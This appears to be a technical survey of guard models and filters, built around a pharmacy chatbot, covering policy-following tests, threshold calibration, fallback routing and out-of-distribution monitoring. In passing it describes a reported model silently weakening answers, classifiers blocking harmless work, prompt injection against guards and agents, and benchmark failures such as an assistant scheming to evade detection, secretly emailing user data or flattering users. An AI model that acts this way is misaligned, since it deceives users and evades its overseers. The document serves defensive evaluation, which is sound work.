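Exact match is a strict measure, so accuracy below 50% is less alarming than it looks. Suppose there are five policies and the guard judges each correctly 86% of the time, independently of the others. It would get all five right about 47% of the time (0.86⁵). OpenAI does not state how many policies it used. With ten, the same exact-match accuracy would require about 93% accuracy on each. Errors also tend to cluster on difficult texts, which raises exact-match accuracy for a given accuracy per policy.

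Exact match also counts a forgery flagged under the wrong rule as an error, although a filter would have stopped it. The share of correct decisions to flag or pass is therefore at least as high as the figures in the table, and probably much higher. Exact match is the more relevant measure for an audit of which rules customers break.

Guard training added 11 to 14 percentage points on the internal test but only 2.5 to 4.2 on the public sets, where a model can already do nearly as well with a general idea of harm. The larger guard is barely better than the smaller one, so the pharmacy could reasonably start with the 20-billion-parameter model.

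OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, and that reasoning takes time and compute. A language model processes a prompt's tokens in parallel but writes its own one at a time, so generating a few hundred tokens of reasoning takes far longer than reading a policy of the same length. OpenAI uses small classifiers to decide which content needs the slower model, and sometimes lets a reply go out while the check is still running. Even so, safety reasoning took up to 16% of total compute in some of its launches.

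OpenAI also tested the guards on exam questions in 14 languages, and the results matter to the pharmacy. At the highest reasoning effort, the smaller guard answered 81.9% correctly in Spanish and 63.5% in Swahili. The test doesn't measure classification, but a guard that understands Swahili less well than Spanish will probably also judge Swahili messages less well.

The other result comes from a test in which a user message tried to make the model output a phrase that the system message had forbidden. The 120-billion-parameter guard resisted 73% of the time and the smaller one 51%, both less often than the models they came from. OpenAI considers this less important because customers should not chat with the guard directly. But the guard processes whatever customers write, so the pharmacy should include such messages in its tests.

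### Deleting the rule that a message breaks

A guard can score well on many tests without using the policy. Requests for help with violence break nearly every policy, and a model that has learned to flag them may do so whatever policy it is given. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tested for this by taking examples that violate a policy and deleting only the violated rule, which changes the correct verdict from "unsafe" to "safe".

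Verdicts flipped to safe in 64% of cases for Qwen3-4B, a small general language model, and in 82% when it reasoned first. They flipped in only 36% of cases for DynaGuard-8B, a guard trained to apply rules supplied with the input. When the entire policy was deleted, all three models flagged almost nothing. DynaGuard-8B therefore seems to need a policy before it flags anything, but often does not need the rule that the example breaks.

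The paper does not make clear whether the percentages count only examples that a model had flagged before the deletion. If they count every example, a model that rarely flags anything has an advantage. Qwen3-4B without reasoning had an F1 of 26.9% with the full policy, so its 64% is hard to interpret. Comparing the reasoning version with DynaGuard-8B is safer because their F1 scores were close (55.1% and 56.6%).

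The same researchers also changed the order of the rules, which should make no difference. DynaGuard-8B's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%, while Qwen3-4B with reasoning stayed at about 77%. GuardReasoner-3B, another specialised guard, improved from 60.7% to 67.1% but gave consistent verdicts on only about two-thirds of the examples, so average accuracy can hide many arbitrary changes in verdict.

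If a guard flags forgeries because of its training rather than the policy, this does no harm, because the pharmacy wants them flagged anyway. The guard can make mistakes where its training and the policy differ. If it was trained to flag medical advice, it may flag the paracetamol question even though the policy allows it. It may also pass the tax return, which the policy forbids, because tax advice is harmless by most standards.

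### The same image under different rules

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PolicyShiftBench, a benchmark built around such differences. It has 265 images, paired with an average of 7.55 policies each. Nearly every image is acceptable under some policies and forbidden under others. A policy for medical education, for instance, may permit nudity that a policy for a family service forbids. To produce the labels, three models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it showed a real weapon, and software applied each policy's rules to the majority answers.

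The Policy Shift Score uses pairs of policies that require opposite verdicts on the same image, and a guard gets credit for a pair only if both verdicts are right. F1 can be misleading here. If half the examples are violations, a guard that flags everything has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 of 67%, but its Policy Shift Score is zero. A guard that tosses a coin for each verdict gets both right in 25% of pairs.

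| Model | F1 | Policy Shift Score | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 19.6% | 1.6% | 0.28 s |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2% | 3.2% | 2.1 s |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8% | 45.5% | 1.0 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70.6% | 50.6% | 6.0 s |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9% | 72.1% | 0.16 s |

The two older guards score far below chance because they nearly always give the same verdict under both policies. This is not very surprising for Llama Guard 4, which was designed for a fixed list of harms. The general models do much better but still fail on about half the pairs.

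### Rules that depend on other rules

Real policies contain exceptions, like the pharmacy's exception for staff who want invented forgeries for training. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on 1,000 conversations, each with a policy at three levels of difficulty. At the first level, the guard can judge each rule separately. The second adds exceptions that waive a rule and conditions that make a rule stricter. The third rewrites the policy in invented terms defined in the prompt, so familiarity with ordinary safety policies helps little.

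The guard has to list every broken rule, typically five to seven out of 16 to 33. The table gives the share of conversations for which its list was exactly correct. In the "one rule" columns, the guard checked each rule in a separate call and was given any related rules.

| Model | Whole policy, level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | One rule, level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
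| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 36.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 37.5% | 28.4% | 5.2% |
| DynaGuard-8B | – | – | – | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Exact match is a strict measure here too, since 54% on 16 independent rules corresponds to about 96% accuracy on each. But the larger gpt-oss-safeguard's fall from 38.6% to 2.0% is too steep for a longer list to explain. Most of the loss disappears when the model judges one rule at a time, so it can apply a rule with an exception but has trouble finding and combining the relevant rules in a long text.

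GPT-5.5 gave no verdict on 7.9% of the conversations, and the scores exclude these. An operator's filter would still have to handle them. The labels also come from majority votes among language models. Experts who checked a sample agreed with more than 90% of the labels, so some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels.

Many of the mistakes came from matching words without checking who said them or in what sense. GPT-5.5 sometimes flagged a chatbot for a forbidden statement that the chatbot had only quoted or denied. The same kind of error could flag a customer who writes "Someone used my name on a fake prescription". Models also often applied an exception because a phrase resembled its condition, even though the context showed that it didn't apply, so a forger who mentions staff training could be wrongly exempted.

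### Remedies and their speed

**Training on paired policies.** Song and colleagues trained PolicyShiftGuard on images with one policy that forbids them and another that permits them. Besides the usual training error, they added a penalty for each pair:

penalty = max(0, m − [s(x, P⁺) − s(x, P⁻)])

Here s is the model's score for "forbidden" on image x, P⁺ is the forbidding policy, P⁻ is the permitting one and m is the required gap. If m is 1 and the scores are 2.0 and 1.8, the penalty is 0.8. A model that gives an image the same score under both policies always receives the full penalty, so it cannot do well by learning which images usually look bad. Without this penalty, the 7-billion-parameter model's F1 fell from 76.9% to 59.2%.

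PolicyShiftGuard-7B's advantage is smaller on policies that differ from those in training. It judged 69.9% of examples correctly under those policies, compared with 78.3% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview, but still had the higher Policy Shift Score.

*AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding et al., 2026) applies a similar idea to records of AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. Some training examples keep the record and change the policy, and others keep the policy and change what the agent did. The 8-billion-parameter AdaGuard judged 89.5% of the paper's own test examples correctly, compared with 64.1% for DynaGuard-8B. On DynaBench, the test published with DynaGuard, AdaGuard scored 76.8% and DynaGuard-8B scored 80.1%. Each guard did better on the test published with it, as Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation service had in 2023.

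Based on the published figures, AdaGuard also listed the broken rules exactly in about 57% of its own test examples that contained a violation. Its score across all the test examples was 77.1%, which looks much better than the SafePyramid results, but half of those examples break no rule, so the correct list for them is empty.

**Yes/no questions.** Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, turn each rule into a question, such as "Does this message ask for help altering a prescription?" Their model has 3 billion parameters and answers with a single token. The score comes from the numbers zᵧₑₛ and zₙₒ that the model computes for the two possible answers:

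s(x) = exp(zᵧₑₛ) / [exp(zᵧₑₛ) + exp(zₙₒ)]

In training, Shieldstral is given the same harmful text with a question about the harm it contains and with a question about a related harm it doesn't contain, so it has to use the question to answer correctly. On a test with separately designed categories, it scored an F1 of 91.3%, compared with 94.1% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which reasons at length before answering. In an earlier check, a version trained only on public safety data reached 61.1%, and adding these generated pairs raised this to 84.4%.

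False alarms add up over the questions, as they do over a list of operating limits. If each of 12 independent questions wrongly flags 1% of acceptable messages, the filter wrongly flags about 11% of them. The pharmacy also has to write exceptions into the questions or combine the answers in software.

**Routing to the relevant rule.** *Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) arranges policies in a tree with 73 end points, covering content, computer security, privacy and legal compliance. A classifier with 2 billion parameters chooses a branch at each level, then judges the input under the policy it reaches. It does not have to process the other policies, and it does not write out any reasoning.

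Jev-Guard was 93.7% accurate on 7,033 cases, practically the same as a similar model that generates its answer as text. Its median time was 58 milliseconds, compared with 514 for the text-generating model. The 58 milliseconds cover only the final judgement, and a review that includes routing and a separate permissions check takes about 240 milliseconds on average.

The router's task is easier than it would be at the pharmacy, because the calling software specifies which kind of review is needed. Each request leads to a single end point, so a message that breaks two unrelated rules needs two requests. Performance varied a lot between tasks, and accuracy was exactly 50% on pairs of programs in a test of vulnerable code.

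| Guard | Method | Main result | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | Paired policies | F1 of 76.9% | 164 ms |
| AdaGuard-8B | Changed policies and changed behaviour | 89.5% accuracy, 76.8% on DynaBench | – |
| Shieldstral | One yes/no question per rule | F1 of 91.3% | – |
| Jev-Guard | Routing to one policy | 93.7% accuracy | 58 ms, or 240 ms for a full review |
| LPG-4B | Reasoning compressed into ten internal steps | 84.5% accuracy | 748 ms |

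These results come from different tests and machines, so they can't be used to rank the methods. In tests by Li, Zhao and Xiao, written reasoning increased Qwen3-4B's time per example from 0.24 seconds to 8.4 seconds. Their own guard, LPG, replaces written reasoning with ten steps of internal computation, then names the broken rules. On a version of DynaBench with shuffled and deleted rules, LPG was about one point less accurate than a version that reasons in words, but nearly five times as fast. It beat DynaGuard-8B there by only 0.4 points, so most of its lead in average accuracy comes from a second benchmark, and LPG had been trained on that benchmark's training data.

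Whether reasoning is worth the added delay seems to depend on the policy and how the model was trained. GPT-5.5 gained little from extra reasoning on SafePyramid's independent rules but a lot on the policies with invented terms. When Song and colleagues trained PolicyShiftGuard to reason before answering, it did worse than the version that answers directly. For a short list of separate rules, the pharmacy could try direct yes/no questions first and reserve a reasoning guard for messages that involve exceptions.

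### The written reasoning as evidence

When a customer complains about a blocked message, staff can read the guard's reasoning to see why it was flagged, which a label alone would not show. Suppose the message was "My prescription says 14 tablets, but my doctor told me 28. Who can correct it?" and the reasoning treats it as a request to alter the prescription. Staff can then see that the guard confused asking for a correction with making one, and the pharmacy can add the message to the policy as a permitted example.

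But OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain invented content, including language that does not reflect the policy the model received. OpenAI deliberately put no direct training pressure on the reasoning, because it wants developers to see how such models reach their judgements. AdaGuard's explanations have a similar weakness, because its training reward depends on the verdict and the format but not on whether the explanation is true.

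Guards can also produce a short justification with the label. The OpenAI guide suggests asking for a decision first, then a sentence or two of explanation that cites the relevant rules by number. It claims that this makes the model reason more carefully, but gives no measurements. A justification written after the decision could be a plausible defence of a verdict the model reached some other way.

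The rule numbers are the most useful part of the guard's output, because staff can look up whether the cited rule exists and whether its wording covers the message. They can also delete the rule from the policy and run the message again. If the guard still flags the message but cites a different rule, the first rule was probably not the reason for the verdict.

### Testing a guard on one's own policy

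Published results concern other people's policies, and failures can be very specific. When Hu and colleagues edited rules about how long a company may keep data, one of Jev-Guard's two outputs kept marking six legal 14-day retention periods as unsafe, while the other classified all six correctly. The pharmacy can run a similar test on its own policy with a few dozen messages and no training.

1. **Write the messages.** For each rule, collect some messages that break only that rule and some permitted near-misses. Include messages where the policy differs from common ideas of harm, such as ordinary questions about doses and harmless requests for tax advice.

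2. **Record the starting point.** Run every message with the full policy. If the guard samples its output at random, run each message several times, so that ordinary variation doesn't look like an effect of the edits.

3. **Delete the broken rule.** Take the violations that the guard flagged, remove only the rule each one breaks, and run them again. First check that no other rule covers the message, since a general ban on helping with crimes would still forbid a forgery. If the guard flagged 38 of 40 violations and passes 30 of those 38 after the deletion, the flip rate is 30/38, or 79%.

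4. **Delete an unrelated rule.** Removing the rule about tax should not change the verdict on a forgery. Without this control, a guard that becomes more lenient whenever the policy gets shorter would look as if it were following the text.

5. **Reverse a rule.** Permit tax advice and check that the tax return passes. Then forbid questions about opening hours and check that the guard flags them. The second change matters because a guard that passes anything harmless would do well on the deletions. Count a message as correct only if the guard is right under both versions of the rule.

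6. **Reorder the rules.** Run the messages with the rules in reverse order and in several random orders, and change the rule numbers as well. Count how many messages get the same verdict every time, as well as the average accuracy. If the policy has a rule about which rule wins, make sure that it doesn't depend on their order.

7. **Switch the exceptions on and off.** Send the request for an invented forgery once with a note from the pharmacy's software that the sender is a logged-in member of staff, and once without it. Then have the customer claim to be staff in the message itself, which should not trigger the exception.

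8. **Repeat the test in the customers' languages.** Keep the policy in English and have Swahili speakers write the messages. If the guard follows edits in English but not in Swahili, the pharmacy may need a translation step or a person to review those messages.

9. **Change the set-up and test again.** If deletions fail, try one rule per call. If only the exceptions fail, apply them in software. Run the whole test again after every change to the policy or the model, with some new messages, because wording that fixes the old ones may not work for others.

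## Setting the threshold and deciding what happens to flagged inputs

Whatever a filter's score is based on, its flags are much less useful when unwanted inputs are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a large service receives a million inputs a day and should reject 100 of them, and that its filter has a recall of 45% and a false positive rate of 1%. The filter catches 45 of the 100, but it also flags 1% of the other 999,900 inputs. That is 9,999 harmless inputs, so only about 0.4% of the flags are correct.

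If π is the share of unwanted inputs, r the recall and f the false positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

πr / [πr + (1 − π)f]

Perfect recall would raise this share only to 1%. Lowering the false positive rate helps much more. At 0.05%, about the share of traffic that Anthropic's newest Constitutional Classifiers refused, the filter flags 500 harmless inputs and 8% of its flags are correct. For half of them to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be 0.0045%. Raising the threshold usually lowers recall as well, so a service may need a better score to reach that rate.

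A single threshold or response is unlikely to suit both off-task messages and forgeries, because flags are right more often when the messages they target are more common. If 50 of the pharmacy's 1,000 daily messages are off-task, a filter with the original rates catches about 22 of them and raises nine or ten false alarms, so about 70% of its flags are right. If one message a day comes from a forger, about 4% of the flags for forgery are right.

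### Conformal p-values

The pharmacy can choose a threshold for a given false positive rate without any examples of unwanted messages. It sets aside n acceptable messages as a calibration set, which it must not also use to build the score. The conformal p-value of a new message x is

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as s(x)) / (n + 1)

If four of the 999 calibration messages score at least as high as the new one, its p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005. To aim for a false positive rate of α, the pharmacy flags every message with a p-value of at most α. For α = 1%, it flags a message when no more than nine calibration messages score at least as high.

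To prove that this works, we pool the new message with the n calibration messages and let k be α(n + 1), rounded down. We flag the new message exactly when at most k of the n + 1 scores, including its own, are at least as high as its own. At most k of the pooled messages can meet this condition, because they all score at least as high as the lowest-scoring message that meets it, and at most k messages score that high. If the new message is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, the chance that we flag it is therefore at most k/(n + 1), which is at most α.

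The last step requires the calibration and future messages to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. But suppose the pharmacy collected its calibration set before anyone wrote in Swahili, and Swahili messages score higher. A new Swahili message is then more likely than the calibration messages to have one of the highest scores, so the proof fails. *ConfHit* (2026) mentions extensions for covariate shift, but these generally require an estimate of how much more common each kind of input has become.

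Even when traffic is stable, the guarantee limits only the average false-positive rate over all acceptable messages. If 0.2% of them are in Swahili, the filter could flag every Swahili message and still stay within a 1% limit. The guarantee also does not cover recall. A random score that ignores the message gives valid p-values, but at α = 1% it catches only 1% of forgeries.

The bound also holds only on average over the calibration sets the pharmacy might have drawn. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, point out that an operator with one unlucky set can have too many false alarms indefinitely. For continuous scores, the false positive rate given the calibration set follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. With 999 calibration messages and a target of 1%, the rate has about a 7% chance of exceeding 1.5%. With 1,600 messages, the chance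 is still about 3%.

Bates and colleagues therefore adjust the p-values so that, with a chosen confidence, they are valid for the calibration set the operator actually has. With 1,000 calibration points and 90% confidence, one of their adjustments raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038. This lowers recall, because fewer messages then have p-values below the limit.

They also show how to limit the share of flags that are false alarms, the quantity in the base-rate example. To keep that share at or below q on average, the operator collects a batch of m messages, sorts their p-values from lowest to highest, and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most qk/m. The operator then flags the k messages with the lowest p-values.

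Suppose q is 20% and five of the pharmacy's 1,000 daily messages score higher than all 999 calibration messages. Each of the five has a p-value of 0.001, which equals the limit of 0.2 × 5/1,000, so the pharmacy flags them all. For the service with a million inputs, flagging 50 would require p-values of at most 0.00001, which are only possible with a calibration set of about 100,000 inputs or more. The method also can't flag anything until the whole batch has arrived, so it suits staff who review yesterday's messages better than a filter that must decide at once.

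### From single messages to whole conversations

A threshold that is right for single messages can be far too low for conversations, because each message is another chance for a false alarm. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, argues that operators should set the threshold for the unit at which false alarms burden them, such as a whole task. For the pharmacy, this means taking the highest score in each calibration conversation and comparing the highest score in each new conversation with those.

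The number of independent conversations then matters, not the number of messages. If the pharmacy sets the threshold at the highest of m independent calibration scores, the probability that the true false positive rate exceeds α is at most (1 − α)ᵐ. As in the test of recall on forbidden Swahili messages, 59 cases are enough for a 5% limit with 95% confidence. At the same confidence, a 1% limit needs 299 conversations and a 0.05% limit needs 5,990. One of Gao's tests had only 23 independent calibration cases, which was too few even for a 10% limit, so the procedure set no threshold.

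Gao also shows that a high AUROC does not guarantee good recall at a strict threshold. In another test, monitors used an AI agent's activations to predict whether the agent would carry out an instruction planted in its data. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 unsafe cases at a threshold meant for a 5% false positive rate. This can happen when a few acceptable inputs score higher than everything else. If 6% of acceptable inputs score above every unwanted input and the other 94% score below them all, the AUROC is 0.94, but recall at a 5% false positive rate is zero.

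In the same test, thresholds meant for a 10% false alarm rate produced rates of 18.7% and 20.0% with two other monitors, so the calibration cases did not represent the test cases well. The test was small, and each case combined ten attempts at the same task, which makes false alarms more likely than in a single run. Monitors did much better in two other settings, catching 64% and 72% of unwanted cases at thresholds meant for a 5% false alarm rate.

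Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, apply a more general method called risk control to a model's output as it appears. Their monitor raises an alarm at the first step where the score crosses a fixed threshold. If R̂ is the share of n acceptable calibration conversations that a threshold would flag at any step, they choose the most sensitive threshold that satisfies

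[n / (n + 1)] R̂ + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the permitted false alarm rate. With 999 conversations and ε = 1%, the pharmacy can allow nine false alarms in the calibration set, the same limit as with conformal p-values. This version controls the rate on average over calibration sets. A stricter version replaces R̂ with an upper confidence bound, so that the limit holds with a chosen probability. By an exact binomial calculation, 95% confidence would reduce the nine permitted false alarms to four. Both versions assume exchangeable data.

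In their experiments, false alarms stayed within the limits, but recall depended on the underlying score. It was close to 100% on a dataset for which the researchers used a specially trained harm detector. On conversations from a red-teaming exercise, in which people tried to provoke harmful replies, the score came from Llama Guard and recall stayed below 80%. On mathematics problems, a separate model that checks each step caught over 90% of wrong solutions at a false alarm rate of about 30%. Using the answering model's own token probabilities instead took almost no computation but caught only about half of the wrong solutions.

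Schirmer and colleagues' method can also limit missed detections. The calibration set then consists of labelled unwanted examples, and the operator chooses the least sensitive threshold that keeps misses within the limit. Because of the 1/(n + 1) term, a limit of 5% needs at least 19 examples even if the filter misses none of them. Future forgeries must also resemble the collected ones, which is a much stronger assumption than for dosage questions, since forgers have a reason to change their wording. In the experiments, strict limits on misses led to high false alarm rates. Whichever error the operator limits, the rate of the other depends on the quality of the score.

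### Tuning on convenient outsiders

Many detectors have settings besides the threshold, such as the number of neighbours k in a nearest-neighbour score. Researchers usually choose these settings using a readily available collection of OOD inputs, which may have little in common with the inputs that arrive later. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) tuned the same image detectors on different collections, and the error rates varied enough to change which detector performed best.

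The effect was large in their test of a nearest-neighbour detector, which used ImageNet as the reference and nature photographs as the OOD images. When the researchers chose k using images of random noise, the AUROC was 0.638. It was 0.864 when they used training images with small changes designed to mislead the network. Noise is easy to tell from photographs at almost any k, so tuning on it gives little guidance on which k will separate one kind of photograph from another.

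Their alternative makes outsiders from the training data:

1. Remove some classes at random and train a new copy of the network on the rest.
2. Treat the removed classes as OOD, and measure how well the detector separates them from the remaining ones.
3. Repeat with other random choices, and keep the settings that work best on average.

On the nature photographs, this gave the nearest-neighbour detector an AUROC of 0.860. The method had its clearest advantage with detectors that have three or seven settings, which can overfit to noise. Mondal and colleagues also compared it with tuning on a standard benchmark's OOD images, and call the results generally comparable. In their figures for five detectors and two versions of ImageNet, however, tuning on held-out classes gave better results on near-OOD images in eight of ten comparisons and worse results on far-OOD images in all ten. This makes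 sense because a removed class of animal resembles the remaining classes much more than a picture of a surface texture does.

The method needs the training data and many retrained networks (50 for CIFAR-10), so it cannot directly help an operator who rents a model. The pharmacy could adapt it to a frozen model by removing one kind of message from its own sample and recomputing the centre, which takes seconds. But if it treats questions about side effects as outsiders, it will tune the filter to flag messages it wants to answer. It would do better to collect several sets of messages it does not want, such as tax questions, homework and travel plans, then tune on all but one set, test on the remaining one, and repeat this for each set. If the best setting varies a lot between rounds, the pharmacy should prefer one that does tolerably on every set. It can then set the threshold using acceptable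 messages that played no part in the tuning.

### What each response costs

The cost of a mistake depends on the response to the flag, so the pharmacy should choose its responses together with the thresholds.

| Response | If the message was acceptable | If the message was unwanted |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The customer gets no answer and may leave | The attempt fails, but the sender may try other wording |
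| Ask the user to clarify | The customer writes one more message | An honest mistake gets corrected, but a forger can lie |
| Pass to another model | The answer may be worse or slower | The other model may still comply |
| Send to human review | The customer waits and staff lose time | Staff can stop it, if they recognise it |
| Log only | The customer notices nothing | The harm happens, and staff learn of it later |

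If answering an unwanted message costs H and refusing an acceptable one costs C, refusing every flagged message is worthwhile when

(number of correct flags) × H > (number of false alarms) × C

For the service with a million inputs, H must be more than 222 times C at a 1% false positive rate, and only 11 times C at 0.05%. A request for a dangerous weapon recipe easily meets either condition, but an off-topic request for tax advice probably meets neither.

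Human review is limited by staff time. If each flag takes two minutes to check, the 10,044 daily flags at the 1% rate would take about 335 hours, or 42 eight-hour shifts. At 0.05%, they would take about 18 hours. The pharmacy's forgery filter would produce only about ten flags a day, which a pharmacist could check in 20 minutes.

Given these harms, each kind of unwanted or doubtful message to the pharmacy seems to need a different response. The assistant can politely decline the tax return request and name a better source of help. It should send a flagged Swahili question to a pharmacist, since refusing would leave the customer without the information. It should refuse an obvious request for a forgery, but if a request about a prescription form is ambiguous, it should ask a clarifying question or pass the request to a person.

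### What developers do with flagged requests

Large developers now commonly pass flagged requests to a less capable model. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, monitors for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from early 2026, sent high-risk traffic to the older GPT-5.2. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* describes a different response for each category of request. When a request to Claude Opus 5.5 is flagged, Opus 4.8 answers if it concerns offensive computer security, and Opus 5 answers if it concerns biology. Attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning get a refusal, and no second model answers.

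The user sees a notice and the name of the model that answered. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case the conversation pauses instead and they can edit the message. The classifiers also check files and search results, so text the user did not write can cause the switch.

A weaker answer harms an innocent user less than a refusal does, but the effect can last beyond the flagged message. In the app, the weaker model stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, when developers set up fallback through the API, later turns may go straight to the weaker model for about an hour. An independent test of Claude Fable 5, reported in DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, gives some idea of the loss in quality. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8 and 22.0% on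 all tasks, though part of the gap may be because the diverted tasks were harder.

Anthropic acknowledges that harmless work can trigger most of its classifier categories. When a classifier refuses a request before the model produces any output, Anthropic charges for the request only in categories where it measures few false positives. Refusals for computer security are free, which shifts some of the cost of false alarms from the customer to Anthropic, which sets the threshold. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic states that it chose a "wider safety margin" because the model had become more capable in computer security, and accepts that the classifiers will keep blocking some harmless uses as a result.

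Silent responses have been much more controversial. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its system card disclosed that the model would weaken its answers to some requests about developing advanced AI without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reported a backlash within hours. Anthropic soon told Fortune that it would make these interventions visible and give developers a reason for each refusal. On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison quotes the company's apology for having "made the wrong tradeoff". Hiding an intervention makes it harder for an attacker to learn what triggers the filter. But an honest user cannot report a mistake they do not know about, and may rely on the weakened answer, which could be worse than a refusal if the question is about a medicine.

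Some responses depend on a user's record instead of a single request. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI can suspend access to its most cyber-capable models when suspicious activity exceeds certain thresholds, and customers can appeal before the seven-day period ends. If a business using one of these models sends a separate identifier for each end user, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, the whole organisation can lose access, so the business should be able to tell its customers' requests apart.

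Counting each person's flags can make a mediocre filter more useful. Suppose the pharmacy alerts staff after three flags from one person, using the filter with 45% recall and a 1% false positive rate. If errors are independent, a forger who makes ten attempts has about a 90% chance of triggering the alert, while a customer who sends 50 harmless messages has about a 1.4% chance. But false alarms tend to cluster. A care-home nurse who writes about prescriptions all day could trigger the alert repeatedly, so it should lead to a conversation with staff before any suspension. The forger's first few attempts may also succeed before the alert, so counting is unsuitable where one success does serious harm.

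Logging is useful with any of these responses. At a 1% false positive rate, the pharmacy expects about ten false alarms in 1,000 messages. If the filter starts flagging 30 a day, staff should read a sample before they change anything. If the messages are attempts at forgery, the threshold can stay the same. If they are questions about a newly approved medicine, the calibration set no longer represents the traffic, and the pharmacy needs to draw a new one that includes such questions.

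## Combining filters and testing them on unforeseen cases

The pharmacy can test its filter on every kind of message its staff can think of, but the next forger may try something else. Unforeseen cases are hard to test for, because a case is no longer unforeseen once somebody writes a test for it. Off-the-shelf guard models add to the difficulty because their developers have usually trained them on large collections of harmful requests, so nobody outside the company can list what the training data left out.

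Good results on public test sets are therefore hard to interpret. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guards on public prompts and on 145 newly written ones. The guard with the best overall accuracy, Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. It may have been trained on the public prompts, or the new prompts may have been harder, since many were disguised as business or research requests.

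In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that answers questions about a text with probabilities, on public benchmarks for ten kinds of failure. With one general question per benchmark, its median AUROC was 0.886. Jev can evidently rank texts with many known kinds of failure above texts without them, but its training may have covered similar failures. The same problem arises in image inspection, where *Deciding Without Pointing* (2026) tests a model that looks for product defects and acknowledges that the benchmarks may be in the model's training data, which its vendor does not publish.

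### A benchmark with deliberate gaps

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, avoid the problem by training their own guards. The training set of their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), leaves out seven known kinds of failure so that they can be used for testing.

The guards' training data starts with prompts from a public dataset, to which a language model wrote replies with varying degrees of harmful intent. A second model rated the harm, which gave 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. Each guard is a pre-trained model, without any other safety training, fine-tuned on these labels.

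Four of the withheld sets have unusual prompts. The other three have ordinary prompts with unusual responses.

| Withheld failure | Unusual part | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Prompt | Answers a harmful request that the user has disguised |
| Missing tools | Prompt | Pretends that a tool exists, or that a failed action succeeded |
| Hidden tool use | Prompt | Secretly takes another action, such as emailing the user's data to someone |
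| Insecure code | Prompt | Writes a program with a security hole |
| Scheming | Response | Reasons about a hidden harmful aim and how to avoid detection |
| Extreme sycophancy | Response | Flatters the user instead of telling the truth |
| Controlling | Response | Steers the user into harmful behaviour |

A filter that reads only the user's message has almost no useful evidence in the last three sets. MOOD's guards read the whole conversation, and Tint, in *PROOD*, also examines prompts and responses together.

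Feng and colleagues used a language model to check that the withheld failures were absent from the training data. It usually found matches in fewer than 1% of sampled conversations, though the figure was 7.8% for controlling behaviour. They attribute most of the matches to the checking model's mistakes. The failures may still occur in the enormous pre-training datasets, but Feng and colleagues argue that this matters less because models learn which behaviour is acceptable mostly in post-training.

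### Adding an OOD score to a guard score

MOOD combines the guard's score and the OOD detector's score in a weighted sum:

s(x) = s_guard(x) + λ × s_OOD(x)

The weight λ is needed because the scores have different scales. Mahalanobis distances in these experiments typically ranged from 50 to 100, and the guard's scores were much smaller.

Suppose λ is 0.1 and the threshold is 5. The table gives invented scores for four messages to the pharmacy.

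| Message | Guard score | Distance | Combined score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dosage question in English | −4 | 60 | 2 | Pass |
| Familiar kind of forgery | 6 | 60 | 12 | Flag |
| New kind of fraud | −1 | 90 | 8 | Flag |
| Dosage question in Swahili | −4 | 100 | 6 | Flag |

A filter that flags every score above 0 would miss the new fraud. If the filter also uses the distance, it catches the fraud but flags the Swahili question too.

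Choosing λ with examples of the withheld failures would spoil the test, so Feng and colleagues use only familiar conversations:

1. For each candidate λ, set the threshold so that the filter flags 1% of the safe conversations. There are 2,160 of these, so about 22 score above the threshold.
2. Measure recall on 784 unsafe conversations of the kind the guard trained on.
3. Keep the largest λ that does not lower this recall.

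The chosen λ therefore gives unfamiliarity as much weight as possible without making the filter worse on known harms. The choice is somewhat fragile, because a single conversation out of the 784, or 0.13 percentage points of recall, could decide whether a larger λ is allowed. Choosing λ this way also guarantees that recall on those 784 conversations will not fall, so the small improvement there is not independent evidence that combining the scores has no downside.

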